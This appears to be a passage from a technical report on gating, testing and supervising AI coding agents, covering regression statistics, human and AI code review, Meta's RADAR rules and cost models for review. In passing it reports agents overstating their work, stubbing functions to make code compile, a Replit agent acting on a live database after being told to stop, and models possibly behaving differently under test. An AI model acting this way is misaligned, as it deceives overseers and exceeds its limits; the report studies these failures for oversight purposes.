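*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check if complex runs cost $5 to $15 each. The paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about 3 cents each. The price of a trial depends so heavily on the task and model that a company should measure it before choosing its tiers.

Before switching models, the company should check scores on individual tasks as well as the average. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive GPT models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. Upgrades that raised the average by up to 7.3 points also made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. The questions covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so the share may differ for coding.

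Release decisions can also include manual testing. The *Release confidence strategy* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, requires maintainers to use a preview version for at least a week before its general release. A release manager works through a checklist and confirms that the regular evaluation results are within the average. The document doesn't define how far below average is too low, so the manager has to decide.

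### False alarms and missed regressions

The simplest gate blocks a change if any task fails. Suppose the suite has 50 tasks, the agent passes each one 99% of the time, and the results are independent. A harmless change leaves those rates as they are, but the chance that at least one task fails is

$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 0.395.$$

The gate would block about 40% of harmless changes. Developers would soon learn to rerun it until it passed, or to ignore it.

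Rerunning a failed task and blocking the change only if it fails again reduces false alarms but can also hide real regressions. A healthy task, which the agent passes 99% of the time, fails twice in a row with probability $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000, so the false-alarm rate for 50 tasks falls to 0.5%. But if a change lowers the agent's success rate on one task from 99% to 70%, that task fails twice in a row only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the time, so the gate misses the regression in 91% of runs.

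More trials improve the trade-off. In the table, "caught" means that the damaged task itself triggers the block:

| Rule | Average trials on a healthy agent | Harmless changes blocked | Fall to 70% on one task caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any failure | 50 | 39.5% | 30% |
| Rerun a failed task once; block if it fails again | 50.5 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Rerun a failed task five times; block if any rerun fails | 52.5 | 2.4% | 25% |
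| Run every task five times; block if one fails at least twice | 250 | 4.8% | 47% |
| Run every task ten times; block if one fails at least three times | 500 | 0.6% | 62% |

Rerunning a failed task five times is worthwhile because it adds only 2.5 trials on average and catches almost three times as many damaged tasks as a single rerun. However, no rule that reruns only failures can catch more than 30% of damaged tasks, because the rest pass the first time and aren't run again. Catching more requires running every task several times, so the full suite does that.

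Widespread damage is much easier to detect. If a change lowers the success rate on each of the 50 tasks to 90%, the single-rerun rule detects it 39% of the time and the five-rerun rule 88%. A gate with few reruns can be useful for finding broken prompts and tools, even though it misses most damage to a single task.

These figures hold only if a rerun is independent of the first failure. On an overloaded server, a healthy task may fail six times in a row. Rerunning it later or on another machine reduces this risk.

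Many tasks are also less reliable than 99%. When Podivilov and colleagues ran one unchanged agent five times, 16 of their 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. The agent used a mid-range model, so a stronger one might do better, but requiring every task to pass won't work with a suite like that.

gptme's gate has a similar problem. A test qualifies if the agent passes it at least 85% of the time. If all three tests only just qualified, at least one would fail in 39% of harmless runs. Bob plans to let the gate block merges only if its false-positive rate is below 10% after 30 days. To meet that target with one run each, the three tests would need pass rates of about 96.5%. Until then the gate only posts a comment, so the project can measure the false alarms before they hold anybody up.

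Mullen and Gunderman recommend running evaluations in batches and watching the pass rate over time, rather than blocking pull requests on single runs. A harmful change may then already be in use before anyone notices the pass rate falling. That is tolerable if developers review everything the agent writes. If the agent merges its own login fixes, the company should keep the old version in production until the new one has passed the full suite.

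### Thresholds, baselines and sequential tests

A *fixed threshold* requires a minimum pass rate, such as 90%. It is easy to understand, and it holds the agent to the same standard however many times the company updates the agent. But an agent that normally scores 98% could lose almost 8 points and still pass. An agent whose true rate is 90% would fail about half the time even if nothing had changed.

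Comparing the new version with a *baseline*, the recorded results of an earlier version, detects the drop from 98%. The paired test described earlier suits this comparison. Catacomb runs the old and new versions repeatedly and checks whether each measure has moved outside its normal range. Its tutorial adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering a simple question. Over five runs of each version, the median output rises from 147 to 465 tokens and the median time from 5.1 to 7.2 seconds, so the gate reports a regression.

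Five runs are enough to detect a tripling of output but too few to measure correctness well. In the same example, the normal range for the error rate is 0 to 35%, so one failed run in five would not have counted as a regression. Catacomb's task-by-task test needs at least five tasks, because four losses out of four would occur by chance 1 time in 16, compared with 1 in 32 for five out of five. Catacomb warns users when they have too little data for this test to detect anything. It can also split the runs of one unchanged version into two groups and compare them to check whether the gate would raise a false alarm.

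If the company compares each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points without tripping a gate set at 5 points, even though the agent had lost 10 in total. Using the last version that passed the full suite as the baseline would reveal the loss. The company should rerun that version from time to time, because changes in the test machines or a hosted model can make old results misleading.

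If a gate accepts every update that doesn't cause a statistically significant drop in score, updates pass more easily when a team runs fewer trials. Bhardwaj's solution is to add a third verdict, *inconclusive*. An update fails if the drop is both significant and large enough to matter. It passes only if there were enough trials to have probably detected such a drop. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team needs to run more trials.

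Even with a fixed threshold, a verdict can require many trials. Suppose the agent must pass 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 trials, its 95% confidence interval still includes rates below 85%, so the result is inconclusive. The same 90% pass rate over 200 trials is just enough to pass.

*Sequential testing* saves trials by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. After each trial, it updates the score

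$$\Lambda = (\text{passes})\times\ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} + (\text{failures})\times\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10}.$$

Each pass subtracts 0.118 from the score and each failure adds 0.693, so one failure cancels out almost six passes. The company stops testing and accepts the agent if the score falls to −2.25, and rejects it if the score rises to 2.89. Twenty straight passes are enough to accept the agent, and five straight failures are enough to reject it.

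A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 100. The sequential test needs about 54 on average, whether the agent is still at 90% or has fallen to 80%. Bhardwaj gives 34 for an agent at 80%, but his formula gives 54. Tasks should be run in random order, because starting with the hard ones could make an agent that is still at 90% look worse.

Checking an ordinary $p$-value after every trial doesn't work, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that a test is *anytime valid* if its false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when the tester stops.

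*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to choosing among several proposed edits. The method compares all of them with the current version, then accepts one, concludes that none is better, or keeps the current version without reaching a conclusion. In six recorded series in which a small Qwen model rewrote its own system prompt, the method reached every decision without an error, using 19.4% of the possible results on average. The guarantee covers only one recorded result per version and task, so a rerun or a new set of tasks could still favour a different edit.

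A company can sensibly use sequential testing for frequent updates, where the saved trials add up. It should run the full comparison when switching models, because it also needs to know which tasks got worse. A fixed minimum should apply in both cases.

### Moving tasks, retiring them and changing the rules

A task usually starts in the capability suite and moves to the regression suite once the agent passes it reliably. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* labels each test as one the agent always passes, usually passes or usually fails. New tests should start as "usually passes" and move to "always passes" after nightly runs show they are stable. Whoever writes a test first runs it at least three times. This is a weak filter, since an agent with a 70% success rate would pass three times in a row 34% of the time.

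A task can join the nightly comparison after it passes 30 nights in a row. But a rule that blocks on one or two failures needs stronger evidence, such as 300 trials, which would take two months at five a night.

Anthropic's course recommends turning every production incident into a task, written by the team responsible for the incident and kept in the suite permanently. It also suggests measuring how long it takes to turn an incident into a task. These tasks are valuable because they cover failures that really happened, but each one makes a gate that allows no failures more likely to block a harmless change. If the suite grows from 50 tasks to 100, the share of harmless changes blocked rises from 40% to 63%. The company should recalculate its false-alarm rate as the suite grows, and move older incident tasks to the nightly set if necessary.

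An agent is supposed to pass a regression task every time, so a perfect pass rate is not a reason to retire it. Good reasons to retire one are that the feature no longer exists, the company now wants different behaviour, or another task covers the same failure.

The checks and the pass requirement also need protection from changes. In Anthropic's workflow, the tasks and checks come from the branch under test, so one pull request could both damage the agent and loosen the check that would have caught the damage. The rule that every task must pass is in the workflow file, but the list of triggers doesn't include that file, so a pull request that changed only the rule would not start the suite.

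The course lets the team that owns a configuration change approve it. Changes to a threshold or grader should go in their own pull request and need separate approval from the suite's owner. Before approving one, the owner can apply the old and new rules to stored results to see which past decisions would have been different.

A company will sometimes have good reason to override the gate. For example, a harness update that fixes a security hole may be worth installing even if two documentation tasks fail. The suite's owner should then record which tasks failed, who accepted the risk and when the exception expires, and leave the threshold unchanged.

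## Levels of supervision and what human review catches

A gate on updates can keep a worse agent out of production, but an agent that passes every gate still writes some bad changes. How many of them reach customers depends partly on how much human approval its changes need. Five supervision levels cover most arrangements, and a company can use different ones for different change classes:

| Supervision level | What the agent does alone | What a person must approve |
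|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Proposes code | Every edit, which a developer applies by hand |
| Approval of each action | Plans the next step | Every edit and command |
| Review of each change | Edits, runs and tests code on a branch | Every merge |
| Selective review | Merges changes in low-risk classes | Merges in the other classes, or a random sample |
| Automatic merging with monitoring | Merges everything | Nothing in advance, though people watch for failures and undo them |

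*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead divides agents into five levels by the user's role. As summarised in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the user may be an operator who directs every action, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, an approver who steps in only in specified risky situations, or an observer who can only monitor. The scale describes how involved the user is while the agent works, but not what may take effect without approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang put the coding agent Devin at the approver level, but a company can review every pull request Devin opens or none of them.

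### Supervision and access

Supervision determines who has to approve a change, while access determines what the agent can reach, such as files, networks, passwords and live systems. An agent can merge freely and still hold no production credentials, so it can't access the customer database directly. Another might need approval for every merge but run on a laptop where the database password is stored in a settings file. Reviewing its pull requests wouldn't stop it from deleting customers' records while it worked. Jason Lemkin had told the Replit agent to make no more changes, but it still had access to his live database.

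*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, deleting a table is no easier to reverse when a developer has approved it.

An agent with restricted access still needs supervision. Once the company releases the merged login code, that code runs with the application's access to customer records, so a faulty merge can do damage that the agent didn't have permission to do directly.

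### Approving actions one by one

A human reviewer can be judged like any other detector, by catch rate (the share of bad changes or actions stopped), false-alarm rate (the share of good ones stopped) and time taken. False alarms can be common. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged.

Approvals of individual actions are the easiest to study because the agent harness records them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

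Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation, because not every interruption catches a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and another 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

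The same study estimated that 73% of agent actions through Anthropic's API had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude classified each action in isolation, and the classifications don't show whether the person was paying attention.

People reviewing an agent's commands may often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same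 commands.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

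Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference is a good reason to focus human review on plans and finished changes.

### Reviewing finished changes

Catch rates for finished changes are harder to measure, because someone has to find the bugs that reviewers missed. Evidence on agent-written code is especially thin. The best recent data come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, who collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had discovered the other half afterwards. The researchers then gave AI review agents the changes that had introduced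 the bugs, without hinting that anything was wrong, and counted a bug as caught if one of the agent's five top-ranked comments identified it.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line harness, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues also report that people caught 50% of the bugs, the agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% follows from choosing equal numbers of bugs from before and after merging, so it doesn't measure human skill, and the combined figure depends on that choice too. If people and the agent had missed bugs independently, they would have caught 86% together, so the bugs that people miss also tend to be harder for the agent.

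People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. Reviewers may see less point in asking when no colleague wrote the code, or they may try less hard to understand it, but we can't tell which from comment counts alone.

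Large changes are harder to review. In Yang and colleagues' data, making a change one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds that an agent found the bug by 0.59, so an agent that would otherwise catch 70% of bugs would catch about 58%. Yang and colleagues cite older studies in which human reviewers also made fewer useful comments on larger changes. Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two huge private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

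The number of changes also matters, because reviewers' time is limited. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and that the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

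### What automated reviewers miss

AI reviewers can take over some of this work. The best agent's catch rate in Yang and colleagues' tests rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. But the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and developers have to read even the wrong or trivial ones. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved the developers no time.

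Some models are better at finding more severe bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones. Two of the other models tested showed no clear difference by severity.

In Yang and colleagues' study, AI reviewers opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Relying on such descriptions is particularly risky with coding agents, which often overstate what they have done. A company could withhold the coding agent's description from the AI reviewer, or at least have the reviewer run the code, which reviewers in the study did in only 8% of their turns.

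AI reviewers are especially weak on the instructions that govern agents, such as the `CLAUDE.md` file in which deleting a line exposed customers' data. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to such files. Three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict, so the AI reviewers' other comments may still have been useful. But they paid far more attention to formatting than people did, and far less to what was missing. A person should review these files even if the agent merges ordinary code on its own, because no automated test can determine whether a rule should exist.

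### Rules at Meta and Amazon

Meta built RADAR to deal with its backlog. The system decides which changes can merge without human review, and Adams and colleagues describe its rules in unusual detail.

Scripts that always make the same kind of edit need approval only once. Each change written by a language model goes through its own checks. A risk model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, an AI reviewer must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk, and automated checks must pass.

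Much of the agents' work follows *runbooks*, reusable instructions for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. Before its changes can merge without human review, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. If the record is strong, any change in the safer half of the risk model's ranking can merge. Otherwise, only changes in the safest 20% can. Daily limits prevent any one runbook from producing too many changes, and a denylist permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Meta also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure without human review.

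The default is stricter for changes written by people, since only the safest 5% qualify. These changes also can't modify open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta reverses them a third as often as other changes, and they cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference must come from choosing safe changes to merge. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if nobody reviewed either group. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify changes that are safe to merge automatically, but little evidence of how well the AI reviewer would do on riskier ones.

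Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after a disruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, which its cloud customers use to track their spending. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, and according to the technology news site The Stack, the company said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. An employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Both accounts can be true, since one is about access and the other about supervision. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

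Whether Amazon introduced a second rule is in dispute. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email from the head of Amazon's shopping technology, who reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing the requirement. It says that only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times, adds that a document for the meeting on the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was later deleted. The sign-off rule is therefore poor evidence of what large companies do. It also might not have prevented the wiki incident, because the mistake was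 in the advice, which a code reviewer might never have seen.

### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he supervised the work. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he is an interested party.

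Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the author's reasoning, which protects them from the kind of misleading description that fooled the models in the Selenium task.

The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read it once. Sumner reviewed it selectively, reading much of it alongside the Zig original and otherwise checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he noticed a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told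 the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

He could work this way because Bun already had an excellent test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they ran on the Rust version without modification. They make more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. The agents could also see from the suite what was left to do. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first CI run. Most projects can't count on this much help from their tests. Tests can thoroughly check whether a translation behaves like the old program, but a new feature has no earlier version to match.

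Even so, 19 known regressions got through. In one, the port cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The tests didn't cover it, and the AI reviewers let it pass even though a comment in the code marked the number as a placeholder until a later phase. A person searching for unfinished work could have found that comment in seconds.

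After the merge, the team kept the port out of numbered releases while running 11 rounds of AI security review and testing Bun's parsers with billions of generated inputs.

### Whether people should review every change

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review of most agent-written code. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that are nearly invisible to a human reader. Careful review takes too long, so reviewers approve the code when the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and each approval gives less assurance that the code is correct. Monperrus would have independent agents review the code and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which somebody is legally accountable.

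Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports merging without a person only for narrow changes with minor consequences. They and Monperrus would both let agents merge trivial changes and have people decide on dangerous ones. The two papers differ on ordinary bug fixes and small features, which Monperrus would leave to agents.

The evidence supports Monperrus on single commands, because the testers added almost nothing to the classifier. He offers no new experiment on finished changes, where the best agent missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. He acknowledges that agents may share blind spots and suggests combining reviewers built on different models. When Yang and colleagues merged reviews from three different models, the merged reviews caught slightly fewer bugs than three reviews from a single model, at more than three times the cost of one review. Monperrus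 wants reviewers to reach a consensus rather than have their reviews merged, but the test gives little reason to think that mixing models solves the problem.

The testers' falling catch rate and Meta's backlog both make it doubtful that reviewers stay attentive however much they have to read. The case for reviewing everything assumes that they do. Carefully reviewing fewer, smaller changes seems a better use of the same hours than glancing at all of them.

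A company can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic measured its testers. The login task already has a set of deliberately bad patches, including one that fixes the website but not the mobile app. The company could slip a few of these into the normal review queue, block them from merging whatever the verdict, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject only one in ten, human review of login changes provides little protection, and the company should spend that review time on better tests.

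## From a score to a deployment decision

Suppose a coding agent passes 62% of the 150 tasks in a company's suite, and the head of engineering wants it to merge small bug fixes without review whenever they pass CI. The chain of claims that leads from a score to permission comes down to five premises:

1. The tasks resemble the work the agent will do.
2. The graders track what matters to the company.
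3. The agent in production is the one the company measured.
4. The estimate is precise enough for the decision.
5. Other checks catch the failures, or the company can tolerate those that slip through.

If the company is 90% sure of each premise and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only 59% sure that all five hold.

### Objections to each premise

Once developers know that the agent has permission to merge its own fixes, they may give it jobs they used to do themselves and describe them in a single line. Test tasks built from last year's tidy pull requests don't cover requests like these. The company can run the agent on a random sample of last month's real requests, as written, and see whether the pass rate holds.

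The graders and CI probably miss the same bugs, because the same developers wrote both sets of tests. A bad fix that passes the suite is therefore likely to pass CI too. OpenAI warns that flawed coding evaluations can distort safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. To estimate how many accepted patches are bad, developers can examine a random sample of them. If 13 of 100 are bad, the true share among all accepted patches is probably between 8% and 21%.

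The third premise can fail even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model means the old report no longer applies. A company can likewise suspend its agent's permission to merge whenever the model, harness or tools change, until the new combination passes the suite. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which is harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its safety argument. Tasks copied from real requests, in an environment that looks like production, at least give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

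An agent can have a good total score even when the estimate of its success rate on one kind of work is very rough. If only 12 of the 150 tasks involve login code and the agent passes 8, its true success rate on login code could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. More login tasks would narrow the range. How narrow it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The last premise is the hardest to defend with an average, because reviewers may catch minor mistakes but miss costly ones. The company can measure the catch rate for each type of fault by planting known bad patches in the review queue, as described earlier. But even a good catch rate doesn't show whether review is worth what it costs.

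### When review pays for itself

Let $q$ be the probability that a change is bad even though the tests accepted it, $d$ the share of bad changes that review catches, $r$ the cost of a review, and $L$ the average cost of a bad change that nobody catches. Without review, the expected loss per change is $qL$. With review, it is $q(1-d)L$, plus $r$ for the review itself. Review is cheaper when

$$q(1-d)L + r < qL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad qdL > r.$$

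In the earlier example of a grader that makes mistakes in both directions, an agent with a measured score of 62% had $q = 0.13$. Suppose the catch rate is $d = 0.7$, which is close to what the best AI reviewer achieved on real bugs and may be optimistic for a busy person. Let $r$ be $60, enough for a developer to read the change carefully and run it. A review then prevents an average loss of $0.13 \times 0.7 \times L = 0.091L$, which exceeds $60 when $L$ is above about $660.

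This compares review with no review, but it doesn't show whether the agent is worth using at all. Suppose a good change is worth $300 after paying for the agent. The expected value of each change that passes the tests, in dollars, is

$$\text{automatic merging: } 0.87\times 300 - 0.13L = 261 - 0.13L$$

$$\text{review: } 261 - 60 - 0.13\times 0.3\times L = 201 - 0.039L.$$

Automatic merging is better when $L$ is below about $660. Review is better from there up to about $5,150, where its expected value falls to zero. Above that, the company loses money on the average change even with review.

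Automatic merging remains profitable until $L$ reaches about $2,000, so a company could drop review, see that the agent still makes money, and not notice that it would make more with review. At $L = \$1{,}500$, a change earns about $66 without review and $143 with it.

With these figures, review can be the best option only if it catches at least $60/261$, or 23%, of bad changes. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who did no better on finished changes would not be worth paying for at any $L$. If $L$ is below about $2,000, the company would do better without them, and above that it would lose money with or without them.

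The formula also assumes that reviewers never reject a good change. If they reject 10% of good changes and nobody rescues those, each review costs another $26 on average, and the break-even point for review rises from $660 to about $950. Three other assumptions also make review look more worthwhile than it is: sending a bad change back costs nothing extra, reviewers are as attentive to the fiftieth change of the day as to the first, and they are equally likely to catch cheap and expensive faults.

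The calculation also favors the agent by comparing its change with doing nothing, when a developer could have made the change instead. If the developer's change would have been worth $100 after wages, the agent's reviewed change has to be worth at least $100 too, which lowers the upper limit on $L$ from $5,150 to about $2,600.

The company often doesn't need to know $q$ precisely. If $q$ is between 8% and 21%, review becomes worth its cost at an $L$ between about $410 and $1,070. Anywhere in that range of $q$, review is worthwhile for changes where a failure costs $2,000 and not for those where it costs $50. At $700, the uncertainty could lead to the wrong choice, but that would cost at most about $43 per change.

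### Different rules for different changes

The share of bad changes among those the tests accept depends on how good the agent is at that kind of work and how good the tests are. If $s$ is again the share of changes the agent gets right, and $a$ and $b$ are the tests' rates of false passes and false fails, then

$$q = \frac{(1-s)a}{s(1-b)+(1-s)a}.$$

Suppose the agent gets 95% of library updates and 95% of documentation edits right. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$, only about 1% of the accepted library updates are bad. But tests can't check whether a paragraph is true, so they accept every documentation edit, and 5% of those are bad. For database migrations, which change how stored records are organised, a small test database may reveal only half of the mistakes, making $a = 0.50$. If the agent gets 70% of migrations right and $b$ is unchanged, 19% of the accepted migrations are bad ($q =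 0.19$).

The next table uses the same $d$, $r$ and value of a good change throughout. The losses are invented, so a company would have to put in its own:

| Change class | $q$ | Review pays if $L$ is above | Review alone is not enough above | Assumed $L$ | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edits | 5% | $1,700 | $15,000 | $50 | Automatic merging |
| Routine library updates | 1% | $8,600 | $79,000 | $2,000 | Automatic merging with monitoring |
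| Small bug fixes | 13% | $660 | $5,150 | $1,500 | Review of each change |
| New features | 34% | $250 | $1,350 | $1,000 | Review of each change |
| Database migrations | 19% | $450 | $3,200 | $40,000 | Review, a rehearsal on copied data and a tested backup |
| Login and payment code | 13% | $660 | $5,150 | $50,000 | Suggestions only, until better tests and other safeguards are in place |

On these figures, the head of engineering shouldn't let the agent merge small bug fixes without review. The agent could merge library updates on its own because bad updates are so much rarer than bad bug fixes, even though each one costs more.

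The company should classify a change by the files it touches, not by the agent's description. A fix to a web form that also edits the shared password routine belongs in the same class as login code. Classes can also be too broad. A hijacked library could cost the company far more than $2,000, so it might exclude libraries that handle passwords or payments from automatic merging.

For login code, adding a second reviewer would raise the upper limit on $L$ from $5,150 to about $12,050 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Better tests would help more. Cutting the share of bad changes that the tests accept from 20% to 5% would lower $q$ to 3.6% and raise the limit to about $21,400 with a single reviewer. Doing both would raise it to about $52,700, just above the assumed loss of $50,000. But reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, so the real limit would be lower, and the company would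 also need to reduce the loss from a failure.

### Disasters too rare to show up in tests

Everything so far relies on averages, which a company can't estimate well when most of the expected loss comes from a very rare event. Suppose one change in 1,000 destroys the customer database and costs $1 million. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every change, more than three times what a good change is worth. Yet a suite of 300 independent trials would have a 74% chance of containing no such disaster.

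If the true disaster rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

After 300 trials without a disaster, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a disaster, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. An agent that makes ten changes a day with a 1% disaster rate would cause a disaster every ten days on average. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. At $2 each, they would cost $60,000, but it would be harder to find 30,000 different tasks in which the agent had a realistic chance to destroy something.

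The rule for when review pays also treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equally bad. A large company might accept that, but a $1 million loss could bankrupt a small one. A company should decide separately which outcomes it can't risk, and look for safeguards that work even if its estimate of the agent's reliability is wrong.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the score

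Restricting access is the simplest such safeguard, and the company can apply it to the code the agent writes as well as to the agent. A migration, for example, could run under a database account that can add columns but can't delete tables.

Making changes reversible reduces $L$. If the company can restore its database within an hour, a destructive migration might cost $2,000 in lost business instead of $40,000, which is low enough that review is sufficient. The company should practise restoring the data before relying on this. Some harm can't be undone, such as leaked passwords or emails sent to customers. Staged release limits how many customers a bad change reaches.

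Formal verification proves that a program has a particular property for every input the proof's assumptions allow, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

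Anthropic describes a project in which Claude and the verification company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the compiled program. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the generated inputs had missed, including a memory error in the library libexpat.

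Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. If a model invents a false proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model must try again. A valid proof applies to the code itself, so it doesn't matter which agent wrote the code or how that agent scored on other tasks. For the property it covers, a proof is much stronger evidence than 300 clean trials.

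It is hard to state the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of Anthropic's software kits into formal mathematics and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the program and its specification. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if customers think the specification needs experts. But Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technique, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

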